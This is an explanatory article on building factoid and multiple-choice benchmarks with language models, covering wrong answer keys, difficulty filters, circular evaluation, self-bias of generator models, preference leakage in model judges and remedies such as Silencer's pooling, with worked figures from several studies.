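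The plain prompt produced many wrong answer keys, repetitive wording and difficulty labels that barely matched actual difficulty. It did better on common sense, where its questions were slightly more varied in meaning than HellaSwag's (0.660 against 0.655) and its hardest subset was harder.

To vary the questions, the program gives the model attributes chosen at random from a list the model wrote earlier. The model then writes five candidates, and the program keeps the one whose word entropy differs most from that of the example questions in the prompt. Word entropy rose from 7.1 to 8.6, but variety of behaviour didn't change, so the more varied wording did not make the questions separate the tested models in new ways. The varied wording was still useful because agreement with MATH rose from 0.654 to 0.780.

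A high score for variety of behaviour isn't always good. If models answered every question by tossing a coin, the test would score about 0.5, higher than any test in the study.

### Wrong keys can look like difficulty

BenchMaker checks its answer keys in two ways. The model reviews each part of an item as it writes, and starts again if it finds a mistake. It then answers the finished question several times, and if its most common answer contradicts the key, it compares the two lines of reasoning and picks one.

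The rating for correct answer keys rose from 0.660 to 0.987. The error rate on the hardest subset fell from 54.8% to 43.4%, probably because incorrect keys had been marking models' correct answers as wrong.

Controlling difficulty was harder. Yuan and colleagues first told the model what level to aim for, from elementary to professional, but this hardly worked. On the language questions, the model's own ratings of how difficult its finished questions were had a correlation of only 0.089 with the real error rates. Counting how often its answers disagreed with the answer key worked better, with a correlation of 0.415.

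BenchMaker then shows the model the hardest questions so far and asks for a harder one, giving it strategies such as requiring more reasoning steps. This brought the error rate on the hardest subset back up to 65.0%, but the rating for correct keys fell to 0.922. Some of the new difficulty may again come from wrong keys, because a correct answer counts as an error when the key is wrong. However, agreement with MATH rose to 0.931, so most of the difficulty is probably real.

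The full system's agreement was 0.969 with MMLU-Pro and 0.946 with HellaSwag, and each question cost about half a cent. The 21 models ranged from Microsoft's small Phi-2 to DeepSeek-V3, and a high correlation is easier to get when models vary widely in ability. Using GPT-4o as the generator made each mathematics question about 16 times as expensive and raised agreement with MATH by only 0.002.

The team read 80 items and found problems in six (7.5%). Three had wrong answer keys and three had confusing questions. The judge flagged five items, including only three of those six.

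Yuan and colleagues also argue that wrong keys do little harm to a ranking. Suppose a share K of the keys is wrong, a model's true accuracy is θ, and it matches a wrong key with probability p. Its observed score is then:

(1 − K)θ + Kp

If p is the same for two models, it cancels when we subtract one score from the other, and the better model stays ahead. The gap shrinks to 1 − K times its true size, though, so it takes more questions to detect. But p may not be the same. If 7.5% of keys are wrong, and one model matches half of the wrong keys while another matches a tenth, the first gains three points on the second. The model that gains could well be a close relative of the generator.

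### How finely to divide the questions

A more direct way to get variety is to define categories and generate questions for each. With a tool called DataMorgana, the test builder describes the kinds of question and user, and a language model writes matching questions and answers about documents. *How Fine-Grained Should a RAG Benchmark Be?* (Fensore, Dhole and colleagues, 2026) investigates how many categories a RAG test needs, using 5,872 questions about web pages generated by DataMorgana with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

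Most of the questions varied in complexity, type of answer, or how closely their vocabulary matched the document's. The team divided each of these into two, four or eight categories. They then ran one RAG system, which found documents by matching words and answered with Falcon-3-10B, a model with 10 billion parameters. A program scored each answer by how similar its embedding was to that of the key. If the average scores of the categories are far apart, the categories reveal something about the system. This table gives their standard deviation:

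| Questions divided by | Two categories | Four | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 0.007 | 0.035 | 0.053 |
| Type of answer | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.037 |
| Vocabulary | 0.039 | 0.047 | 0.031 |

"Simple" and "complex" questions scored almost the same, but eight levels of complexity revealed clear differences. For the other two, four categories did best.

Some of the spread is chance, because the smallest categories had only a few dozen questions. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, eight equally hard categories of 56 questions each would still show a spread of about 0.027, not far below the figures of 0.037 and 0.031. Annotators also had trouble telling the eight categories apart. On a sample of 60 questions, they reached only 28.6% agreement, even with credit for choosing the right broader category, compared with 12.5% for random choice.

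Vocabulary had the clearest effect. In a separate experiment with 1,000 questions, the team measured search quality on a scale where 1 means that the right document always comes first. The system scored 0.557 when a question used the document's vocabulary and 0.201 when it used different words. Complexity made no difference to the answers in the second case, since the search had usually failed already. A test whose questions all borrow the passage's words would therefore make this system look much better than it is. (A search method that compares meanings would probably suffer less.)

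Questions that could be answered by copying a few words from the document averaged 0.619, lower than the 0.766 for questions that required comparing concepts, which seems backwards. Scoring by embedding similarity may explain this, since a correct name inside a long sentence can get a low score when the answer key contains only the name. For factoid questions, using a language model as the judge is safer.

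### Why extracted questions tend to be easy

A generator that picks an answer from one sentence and writes a question to match will mostly produce questions about facts that the text states outright. A test-taker who has the passage can often find the answer by looking for the sentence that resembles the question.

Filters can make the test easier still. Suppose a generator writes 800 easy questions and 200 hard ones, all sound, and a round-trip check keeps only those that another model answers correctly. If that model gets 95% of the easy questions and 60% of the hard ones right, 760 easy and 120 hard questions remain, and the share of hard questions drops from 20% to 14%. Calderon and colleagues avoided this by reading the facts their models had failed on, most of which turned out to be fine.

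The opposite filter keeps only questions that models get wrong, which include questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose 5% of 1,000 questions have wrong keys, and a group of models all miss those questions and a fifth of the rest. The filter then keeps 190 questions with correct keys and 50 with wrong ones. The share of wrong keys rises to 21%, so people have to check the remaining questions.

Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, did both when they built FACTS Parametric, a closed-book test of 2,104 factoid questions from Google:

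1. They collected questions that reflect what many users want to know, and chose the least common topics among them.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered each question with a search tool, and they kept the questions whose answers had support on Wikipedia.
3. Five open-weight models tried the questions without searching, and the team kept only those that all five missed.
4. Three people checked each remaining question and answer, and corrected or rejected the faulty ones.

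The resulting questions include "who played harmonica on the rockford files theme song" (Tommy Morgan). Cheng and colleagues used open-weight models in the third step to avoid selecting questions that the proprietary models on their leaderboard happened to miss.

Another approach is to make an easy question harder while keeping the same short answer. For FACTS Search, a companion test for models with a search tool, the same team replaced the main name in a question with a description. "What is the birthplace of John Lennon" becomes "What is the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse", so the model also has to work out who the question is about.

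Difficulty alone isn't worth much in a test question. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, had an AI agent write 6,000 closed-book questions from professional and academic sources. The agent tested them on models from many companies to make sure they were hard. One rejected question was about the exact date the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, which few models would know but most users wouldn't care about.

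### Questions that separate examinees

A question that everyone gets right, or everyone gets wrong, can't help rank anyone. If k of n examinees answer a question correctly, it separates k(n − k) pairs of examinees. With ten examinees there are 45 pairs. A question that five get right separates 25 of them, and one that nine get right separates nine.

The question should also separate them in the right direction. Item discrimination is a measure of this. One simple version takes the share of the top half of examinees who get the question right and subtracts the share of the bottom half:

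D = p(top) − p(bottom)

If four of the best five examinees answer a question correctly and one of the worst five does, the question's discrimination index is D = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A question with an arbitrary answer key will usually have a D near zero, and a clearly negative D is a sign of a wrong key.

How well a question discriminates depends on which models are tested. A question about a short passage may distinguish between small models that run on a phone but not between the best models of late 2026. Questions that every model answers correctly are still useful for checking that a system meets a minimum standard, such as reading doses correctly from a hospital's own records.

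### What factoid questions can still measure

Strong models now answer most passage-based factoid questions correctly when they have the passage, as did even the small model in Gu and colleagues' study. Open-book factoid tests can still compare small models or detect a fault in a system, but they are of little use for determining which leading model is best.

They remain useful for RAG, because the system has to find the passage first. Fensore and colleagues' results suggest that some of the questions should use words that aren't in the document.

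Closed-book tests still separate strong models, but scores are rising fast enough that their questions will need regular replacement too. When Cheng and colleagues published FACTS Parametric in December 2025, scores ranged from 15.7% to 76.4%. In March 2026, The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter, reported 78.93% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. On AA-Omniscience, the highest accuracy in November 2025 was 39%. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, yet the highest accuracy on the new version is 68%, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

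A closed-book score also depends on how willing a model is to guess. These are some of the original FACTS Parametric results:

| Model | Correct, all questions | Correct, questions attempted | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 77.6% | 1.4% |
| o3 | 57.0% | 58.2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 64.3% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 49.6% | 67.6% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 15.7% | 18.4% | 14.4% |

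GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast have similarly low scores in the first column, but GPT-5 mini declined two thirds of the questions and answered half of the rest correctly. Its score may understate how many questions it could have answered correctly, or it may just have been good at identifying the ones it could answer.

One solution is to tell every model to guess. Epoch AI, a research group that does its own runs of Haas and colleagues' test, found that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. In August 2026 it began telling models "This is a guessing game, not a test", with no penalty for wrong answers. Among the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%.

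Artificial Analysis instead includes the decision to answer in what it measures. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer doesn't lower the score. Claude Fable 5.1's net score is 46, which means about 22% of its answers were wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54. Its net score and its rate of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right (11%) imply that it answered about 59% correctly and about 5% wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 would suit someone who wants the model that gets the most facts right, but Gemini 4 Carbon would be better for someone who can't easily check the answers.

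## What makes an evaluation circular

A generated test can have correct keys, varied questions and the right level of difficulty, and still be unfair to some of the models that take it. In a circular evaluation, the examinee or a related model has shaped the questions, key or filter in its own favour. The case for worrying about this rests on three premises:

1. The generator shapes the questions, their wording and the answer key.
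2. What it produces suits what it, or a related model, does well.
3. People read the score as ability relative to other models.

If all three are true, the test makes the generator look better than it is. Each can also be false, or true only to a small degree, so a model can sometimes take a test it wrote without much advantage.

### Where the answer comes from

A generator that works without a source passage, like BenchMaker, supplies everything, including the facts, while one that extracts its answers from a passage supplies much less. In the World Series item, a person wrote the sentence containing "1903" and the model copied the date. Even if the model had learned a wrong date in training, the answer key would still be 1903, and the model would get the item wrong when it was tested closed-book.

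The generator still determines which facts the questions cover. It could have produced a question about Boston's opponents instead of the date, and it may tend to produce questions about facts that were common in its training data. It can also pair a question with the wrong answer, as Shakeri and colleagues' generator did with the "mutation analysis".

In *Silencer*, a follow-up to BenchMaker, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these influences. To test the effect of wording, they had a model rephrase a human-written test but kept the human answer keys. To test the effect of question choice, they took the model's own questions and had OpenAI's o3-mini rephrase and answer them. To test the effect of the keys, they kept the human questions but used the model's answers as the key. Each time, they measured how much the model's score rose compared with the average of a group of models.

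All three changes helped the model, but the answer keys had the largest effect. The keys accounted for 67% of the combined effect in mathematics and 80% in language understanding, the choice of questions for 18% and 11%, and the wording for 15% and 9%. These tests had no source passages, and o3-mini marked about 12% of the generators' mathematics keys as wrong. Copying the keys from a reliable text should therefore remove much of the problem.

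*Silencer* also includes a short proof that models tend to do well against their own keys. Let pᵢ(y) be the probability that model i answers a question with y. If the model writes the key and later answers the question independently, the two match with probability Σ pᵢ(y)². If model j writes the key, they match with probability Σ pᵢ(y)pⱼ(y). For T models, the average match with a model's own key exceeds the average over all pairings of examinee and key by:

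(1/2T²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σ_y (pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y))²

A sum of squares can't be negative, so on average models match their own keys at least as often as they match each other's. Suppose model A answers "1903" 80% of the time and "1905" 20% of the time, while model B answers "1903" 40% of the time and "1905" 60% of the time. A matches its own key 68% of the time and B matches its own 52% of the time, but each matches the other's key 44% of the time. These percentages are the same whichever year is correct.

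The result doesn't hold for every individual model. If model A outputs "1903" 60% of the time and model B always does, A matches its own key 52% of the time and B's key 60% of the time. The proof also assumes that a model has the same information when it writes the key as when it takes the test, but a generator that reads a passage before writing the key has more.

### Whether the questions suit the model that wrote them

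A model that is given a passage can write questions it could not answer from memory. In *AutoBencher*, Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write questions from Wikipedia articles, then tested 17 models, including GPT-4 Turbo, on them without the articles. The best model got 68% of the economics questions right. When GPT-4 Turbo wrote economics questions without any articles, the best models made no mistakes and the median model scored 95%.

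A model that writes questions from an article sees the information being tested, but it doesn't retain it afterwards. When GPT-4 Turbo took the closed-book test it had written, it had to rely on its training, like the other models. It scored below Claude 3 Opus, and the GPT and Claude models ranked in the same order when Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the questions.

This is good evidence against a large advantage, though a model could gain a few points and still come second. About 5% of the answer keys were wrong, so GPT-4 Turbo could have gained at most about five points on a rival by repeating those mistakes.

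Questions can also hint at their intended answers. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had 13 models write multiple-choice questions about concepts that don't exist, so knowledge couldn't help. The models chose the intended answer 54% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The best scores mostly came from the model that wrote the questions or others in its family.

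In a second version, the model first invented a textbook paragraph and then based the question on it. The examinees never saw the paragraph, yet they chose the intended answer 86% of the time. Model family mattered much less than in the first version, and the same four strong models did slightly better than the rest on almost every model's questions. One hint was the length of the options. For most of the models that wrote questions, the intended answer was the longest option more than half the time.

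The effect should be much weaker for factoid questions with free-text answers, which have no options to compare. In multiple-choice tests, the order of the options also matters. Zhou and colleagues normally shuffled the options, but keeping the generator's original order raised some models' scores on their own questions by as much as ten points.

A model that writes a test can also avoid what it does badly. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had three models write texts for translation tests, including texts in Bemba, a language of Zambia. When Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote only the Bemba text, its later translation into English had an error score of 8.49. When it wrote the text together with a reference translation, the score was 2.73, apparently because it had kept to sentences it could translate. Similarly, a model that writes questions and answers from memory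 will mostly ask about things it knows.

Repetitive text can also favour the model that wrote it. About 22% of Gemini's texts in the low-resource languages were full of repeated phrases, and models translated their own repetitive texts better than other models did. In English, all three models wrote varied text, and the advantage nearly disappeared. Factoid questions in English or another major language are therefore less likely to have this problem than questions in Bemba.

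### Gains that everyone shares

If a generated test is easy for every system, all the scores go up and the ranking may not change. Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025) studied this with search systems in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*. They used 82 queries, 51 written by people, 18 by GPT-4 and 13 by Google's T5. Both people and GPT-4 had judged which documents were relevant.

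Nearly all systems scored higher with GPT-4's judgments. On a measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1, the estimated increase, from a statistical model, was 0.069 for traditional systems and a further 0.032 on top of that for systems built on GPT models. Only the extra 0.032 can move a GPT-based system up the ranking. On another measure, the shared increase was 0.207 and the extra increase for GPT-based systems was 0.018, which could be due to chance.

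Shared errors can be large without changing the models' ranking much. In *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark* (Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad, 2024), GPT-4o wrote a test of how well six models classify air travellers' requests. The models' scores typically differed by about 33 points from their scores on real requests, but only two neighbouring models swapped places.

Like a lenient judge, a shared gain matters mainly when there is a pass mark, because it can lift a bad system over it.

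### What it is worth to repeat a wrong key

The advantage from wrong keys is easy to calculate. Let e be the share of items with a wrong key, a the examinee's accuracy on correctly keyed items, and r how often it repeats the key's error on the others. Then:

score = (1 − e)a + er

BenchMaker gives the same formula for wrong answer keys in different notation. Wrong keys should not change the ranking if r is about the same for every examinee, but a generator that wrote the keys from memory is likely to have a much higher r than the other examinees.

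Suppose 10% of the keys are wrong:

| Examinee | a | r | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | 0.80 | 0.7 | 79% |
| Close relative of the generator | 0.80 | 0.5 | 77% |
| Equally able rival | 0.80 | 0.1 | 73% |
| Better rival | 0.86 | 0.1 | 78.4% |

The generator scores six points higher than its equally accurate rival, and it also outscores a rival whose true accuracy is six points higher than its own. A rival with the same r would need an accuracy of about 87% to match the generator's score. That score, 79%, is slightly below the generator's true accuracy of 80%. The generator looks too good only in comparison with its rivals, so nobody could detect the problem from its score alone.

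The rival's r of 0.1 may be too low for multiple-choice questions. To repeat the key's error, an examinee has to miss the right answer and then pick the same wrong one. When two models are both wrong, they often pick the same wrong option. Besides the 60% agreement on four-option questions, Kim and colleagues found 42% agreement on a leaderboard where most questions had ten options. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

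If the rival in the table misses the right answer on half of the wrongly keyed items and gives the keyed answer on 60% of those misses, its r is 0.3. Its score rises to 75%, and the generator's lead shrinks from six points to four.

When unrelated models make the same mistakes, the test becomes less unfair, but wrong keys become harder to find. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the answers of 37 models to the human-written test MMLU-Pro. On seven questions, at least 36 models picked the same "wrong" option. In six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. These faults showed up because the models agreed with each other but not with the key. If a model had written the key and the others had shared its mistake, their answers would have matched the key and would not have exposed the fault.

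Kim and colleagues also tried using one model's answers as the key for all the others. Models less accurate than the one that supplied the key scored too high, especially those from the same company. More accurate models scored too low because they lost a mark whenever they were right and the key was wrong. Keys that a model writes from memory are therefore particularly bad for identifying models better than the one that wrote them.

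When answer keys come from a passage, r depends on how the error in the key arose. If the generator misread the passage, it probably won't repeat the mistake in a closed-book test, because it no longer has the passage. In an open-book test, it may misread the passage the same way again. If the passage itself was wrong, any examinee that learned the same false claim in training will score higher, whether or not it is related to the generator.

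### How a filter can favour a model

A filter can give a model an advantage even when every reference answer is correct. If the filter keeps only the questions that model F answers correctly, F will score 100% on the finished test under the same conditions. An equally good model that finds different questions difficult will score lower.

In a round-trip check, F has the passage, so passing shows only that it can find the answers in a text. If the examinees later take the test closed-book, F may remember few of those answers.

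Randomness in F's answers reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Suppose F always gets 500 of 1,000 questions right and has an even chance on each of the others, so its expected score is 75%. The filter keeps the 500 and about 250 of the rest. When F is tested again on these 750 questions, its expected score is 625, or 83%. An equally accurate model whose errors are independent of F's would still be expected to score 75%.

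A filter that keeps only questions a model gets wrong has the opposite effect and puts that model at a disadvantage, which is why Cheng and colleagues filtered with open-weight models. *AutoBencher* looked for topics on which GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Mistral models did badly, then tested all three on the resulting questions. This lowered the scores of all three, even though GPT-3.5 Turbo is related to the model that generated the questions.

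*TimeSeriesExamAgent* (2026), which generates questions about data that change over time, rejects a question template only if a model expected to be weaker outperforms one expected to be stronger. This filter is described as having no effect on the ranking of other models, but it can affect the ranking of the models it uses. Suppose two models are equally good and the builder expects the first to be better. On 100 templates, each does better on 30 and they tie on 40. Rejecting the 30 that the second model wins leaves 70 templates, on which the first model wins 30 and loses none, so it appears clearly ahead.

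### From the same model to an unrelated one

If the same model writes the questions and keys, filters them, takes the test and grades the answers, these advantages can add up. Search research offers a partial example. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) used a model-based grader called Umbrela to reorder the results of systems from a public competition, then used Umbrela again to grade the reordered results. Human judgments put these systems between 0.68 and 0.72, but Umbrela gave them inflated scores. Umbrela had ranked the original systems much as people did, but after the reordering it no longer agreed with people about which of the top systems were better.

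Some of the improvement was probably real. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* reports that reordering results with a model judge also improves them by human standards. The mistake is using the same judge to measure the size of the improvement.

**Two fine-tuned versions of one base model.** Suppose a Llama model fine-tuned on SQuAD writes the benchmark and an ordinary Llama chat model takes it. Both learned most of their facts in the same original training, so they probably share many gaps and false beliefs. If the generator writes the answer key from memory, this is almost as bad as testing the generator itself. If it extracts the answers from a passage, the main thing the models share is a tendency to pick certain facts, which fine-tuning on SQuAD will have partly changed.

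Kim and colleagues found two related Llama models that gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. Most related models agree less often than that. Across the 349 models on one leaderboard, sharing a base architecture was associated with about eight percentage points more agreement on wrong answers, and sharing a developer with about seven.

Model names do not reliably show which models are related. Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

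**A student trained on the generator's output** can learn the generator's style and any false claims in the training text, but it won't learn a mistake about baseball from examples that never mention baseball. Its r on a closed-book test should therefore usually be lower than that of a model with the same base as the generator. The generator can also be the student. For example, a test written by Teixeira de Lima and colleagues' small generator may suit its teacher, Llama 3 70B.

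An evaluation can be circular if the model being tested was trained on questions from the same generator. For example, a company might generate 10,000 questions from its documents, fine-tune a model on 9,000 and test it on the other 1,000. Even if no question appears in both sets, the model has learned how the generator formats its answers. If the generator gives years without "in", the model will answer "1903" and be marked correct, while another model that answers "in 1903" fails exact match. If the generator often confuses the date of a document with the date of the event it describes, the model may learn to make the same mistake and be marked correct for it.

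The model may also have learned what is in the documents, which could be what the company wanted. To distinguish this knowledge from familiarity with the generator, the company could test the model on questions that people wrote about the same documents.

A small model that extracts answer keys from passages and never takes the test has no score of its own to inflate. If it is unrelated to all the examinees, they should have similar values of r, and the second premise of the argument for circularity does not hold. The test may still be poor, because wrong keys also narrow the gaps between examinees' scores.

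Rahmani and colleagues' results fit this pattern. GPT-4's judgments gave no significant extra gain to systems built on T5, which comes from a different company. Still, a team has to find out how the systems it tests are built. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), which presents a method for generating questions and answers to grade reports, warns that circularity can arise by accident when a system and its evaluation use the same underlying model or similar prompts. In the paper's tests, tying the questions to source documents and using a model from a different family protected against this.

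### Leaked questions and biased judges

Circularity is easy to confuse with the leakage of test questions into training data, which can happen even when the examinee and generator are unrelated. One way to tell them apart is to have the same generator write new questions about new passages, which should remove an advantage from leakage but not one from circularity.

Leakage of a human-written test and a model's unfair gain on its own generated test can also hide each other. In *Silencer*, some models did relatively worse on generated tests than on the human-written ones used for comparison, and a statistical check indicated that the human-written tests had leaked to those models. If leakage raises a model's score on the human-written test, any unfair gain on its own test will look smaller than it is.

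A separate problem is that models used as judges tend to rate their own text more highly, which can happen even when people wrote all the questions. Xu and colleagues had an independent program score the translations to isolate the effect of writing the test, and used human-written texts to isolate the effect of judging. Both effects favoured the model doing the writing or judging, and the bias was larger when one model did both than when it only wrote the test.

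A judge may give its own answers high marks because they are good. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore proposes comparing the judge's scores with trusted reference judgments, so that high marks for good answers don't count as evidence of bias. Exact match avoids the problem entirely, and a judge that only compares a short answer with a key has little room to favour its own answers.

### Preference leakage

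A judge can also favour models that were trained on text it wrote. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named this problem, which arises when the model that produced an examinee's training data is the same as the judge or related to it.

They took 30,000 prompts from a public dataset and had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer all of them. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B and of Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. The original three models judged the fine-tuned models in head-to-head comparisons on two sets of open-ended questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

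The preference leakage score measures how much better each student does with its own teacher as judge. Let W(i, j) be the share of comparisons that teacher i's student wins when teacher j is the judge. For student i, take the average of its two win rates:

A = (W(i, i) + W(i, j)) / 2

Student i's contribution is (W(i, i) − A)/A, where W(i, i) is its win rate with its own teacher as judge and A is its average win rate across the two teachers. The preference leakage score is the mean of the two students' contributions. If each student wins 60% of the time with its own teacher as judge and 40% with the other, A is 50% and the score is 20%.

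The score was 23.6% for the Mistral students and 27.9% for the Qwen students when the teachers were GPT-4o and Gemini. It was 16.4% and 21.9% with Llama and Gemini, but only −0.1% and 1.7% with GPT-4o and Llama. Every large score involved Gemini, so three teachers are too few to show how common the problem is.

The researchers then varied the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data, using Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair:

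| Writer of the training data | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge itself | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| A student of the judge, answering the same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| A student of the judge, answering new prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| A model from the judge's family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| A model from the judge's family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

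The preference barely weakened after a second round of training. Merely belonging to the same model family had a much smaller effect. However, the lowest figures come from the older judges GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and weaker judges may just be less consistent.

The score also depended on the method of training. Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers gave the 23.6% in the table. Training on the teacher's choices between pairs of answers gave 5.2%, and putting a few of its answers in the prompt gave −2.7%. When the team mixed the teacher's answers with other data, the score rose with the teacher's share, with no clear threshold below which the mixture was safe.

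The judges favoured their own students' answers without seeming to recognise them, and did no better than chance when asked to identify them. But a small classifier could tell which of three students had written an answer 82% of the time, so the answers did carry traces of the teacher. In another experiment, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when a different model rewrote the answers to remove their style.

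Preference leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and higher on writing and programming. It should therefore be small in a factoid test with a model as judge, and it can't occur with exact match. But a wrong answer in the key can favour the generator as easily under exact match as with a judge.

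## How much models gain on tests they wrote, and what reduces it

A model that scores 90% on its own test may have an unfair advantage, or the test may be easy. To find out which, researchers compare the model with others that take the same test, then check whether it does equally well against them on tests it didn't write. On tests with right and wrong answers, they have found average gains ranging from zero to about 14% of a typical score.

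### Comparing a model with the rest

In 2024, Maheshwari and colleagues made an early measurement of how much models gain on tests they wrote. They used six models, two each from the GPT, Llama and Mixtral families. Each model generated test data for three tasks: classifying requests, rating how similar two sentences are, and finding names in a text. All six models then took all the tests.

The bias factor is how far a model scores above or below the six-model average on its own test, minus the average of that difference on the other five models' tests. For example, a model that scores 5 percentage points above average on its own test and 3 above average on the others has a bias factor of 0.02.

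The effects were small and mixed. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest bias factor, about 0.06 on average, but more than half of that came from a single set of tweets. GPT-4o's was 0.03, and both Llama models did slightly worse on their own data. (Llama 3 70B's six results average −0.016; the paper's figure of −0.095 is their sum.) The mean over all six models was about 0.01. Maheshwari and colleagues concluded that smaller models favour their own data more, but this was true only of the Mixtral pair.

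In *Silencer*, Yuan and colleagues divided scores instead of subtracting them and used a human-written test for comparison:

self-bias = (model's score on its own test / average score on that test) − (model's score on the human-written test / average score on that test)

Suppose a model scores 66% on its own test, where a group of reference models averages 60%, and 70% on a human-written test, where the same group also averages 70%. Its self-bias is 66/60 − 70/70 = 0.10, which equals 6 points on its own test.

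Seven models generated multiple-choice tests with BenchMaker: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen-Plus, QwQ-32B and a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained further. Their average self-bias, measured against MATH and MMLU-Pro, was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding, which would be about 6 and 3.5 points on a test with an average score of 60%.

The seven models were also the reference group, so their ratios average exactly 1 on any test, including the human-written one. The average self-bias is therefore their average ratio on their own tests minus 1, so leaked MATH questions can distort the self-bias of individual models but not the average of 0.103.

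Differences in test difficulty can still affect the average ratio. Suppose a strong model writes a hard test and scores 52% where the average score is 40%, while a weak model writes an easy test and scores 81% where the average is 90%. The ratios of their scores to the test averages are 1.3 and 0.9. The mean of these ratios is 1.1, which can look like self-bias even if neither test favours its writer.

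### Which part of the test helped most

When Yuan and colleagues let the model supply only one part of the test, they measured these self-biases:

| What the model supplied | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Answer keys | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wording | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| The whole test | 0.103 | 0.058 |

The first three rows add up to 0.137 and 0.068, more than the self-bias on the whole test. The team attributes 67% and 80% of those sums to wrong keys. The sums may be larger because the models wrote keys for human questions in this experiment, and may have made more mistakes on them than on their own questions.

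The figures for question choice also depend on answer keys from o3-mini, which were used because getting human keys for every setting was impractical. Two of the seven generators, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, come from the same company as o3-mini. If they share some of its mistakes, part of their gain from wrong keys will be counted in the row for question choice.

### Four remedies

*Silencer* is also the name of a method for reducing self-bias by combining several generators. It has four steps:

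1. **Shared attributes.** Each generator lists attributes that a question could have, such as its topic, with possible values for each. Every generator then reads all the lists and merges the best entries into its own. The program draws attributes from the merged list at random to guide each new question.
2. **Cross-paraphrasing.** A randomly chosen generator rewords each question without changing its meaning.
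3. **Label calibration.** All the generators answer the question. The one that wrote it reads their answers and reasoning, then decides whether to change the key.
4. **Weighted pooling.** The program combines the generators' questions into one test of the original size, taking more questions from generators that seem less biased.

The team tested the steps with random selections of generators and a larger set of reference models, so the starting figures here differ slightly from those above:

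| Version | Mathematics | Language understanding | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchMaker alone | 0.121 | 0.080 | 0.110 |
| With shared attributes | 0.118 | 0.075 | 0.106 |
| With cross-paraphrasing | 0.107 | 0.076 | 0.111 |
| With label calibration | 0.111 | 0.058 | 0.102 |
| With all three | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.093 |
| All three, pooled equally | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| All three, weighted pool | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

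Pooling accounted for most of the reduction in self-bias. The first three steps together removed only 17% of the bias in mathematics, 36% in language understanding and 15% in common sense.

Label calibration did surprisingly little to reduce self-bias, considering that wrong keys were the main cause. In mathematics it reduced self-bias less than cross-paraphrasing did. This is probably because most wrong keys were not corrected. When graded by o3-mini, the share of correct keys rose only from 87.7% to 89.2% over the first three steps, and the keys of one generator, Gemini 2.0 Flash, got slightly worse. The model that wrote the key also makes the final decision, so it can keep its own wrong answer even after being shown six correct ones.

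The weights are based on the idea that a biased test will disagree with the others. The program starts with equal weights and calculates each generator's score on the combined test. For each test, it then calculates the correlation between the generators' scores on that test and on the combined test. It makes the weights proportional to these correlations, counting negative ones as zero, and repeats the process until the weights stop changing. For example, if three tests have correlations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, their new weights are 45%, 40% and 15%.

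Yuan and colleagues repeated the experiment with AttrPrompt, a simpler way of generating questions. They report that self-bias, averaged over both methods and all three subjects, fell from 0.113 to 0.009. The correlation with human-written tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833. Some of the rise in correlation may be unrelated to self-bias, because a test from several generators also averages out their other quirks. The whole procedure used about 30% more tokens.

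### What pooling leaves behind

The benefit of pooling grows with the number of generators:

| Generators | Self-bias, equal shares | Self-bias, weighted | Correlation with the human-written test, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.031 | 0.030 | 0.912 |
| 4 | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.936 |
| 5 | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.949 |
| 6 | 0.011 | 0.008 | 0.951 |
| 7 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.955 |

Weighting barely helps with three generators because each correlation then depends on the scores of only three models. With seven generators, the estimated weights closely match their true self-biases.

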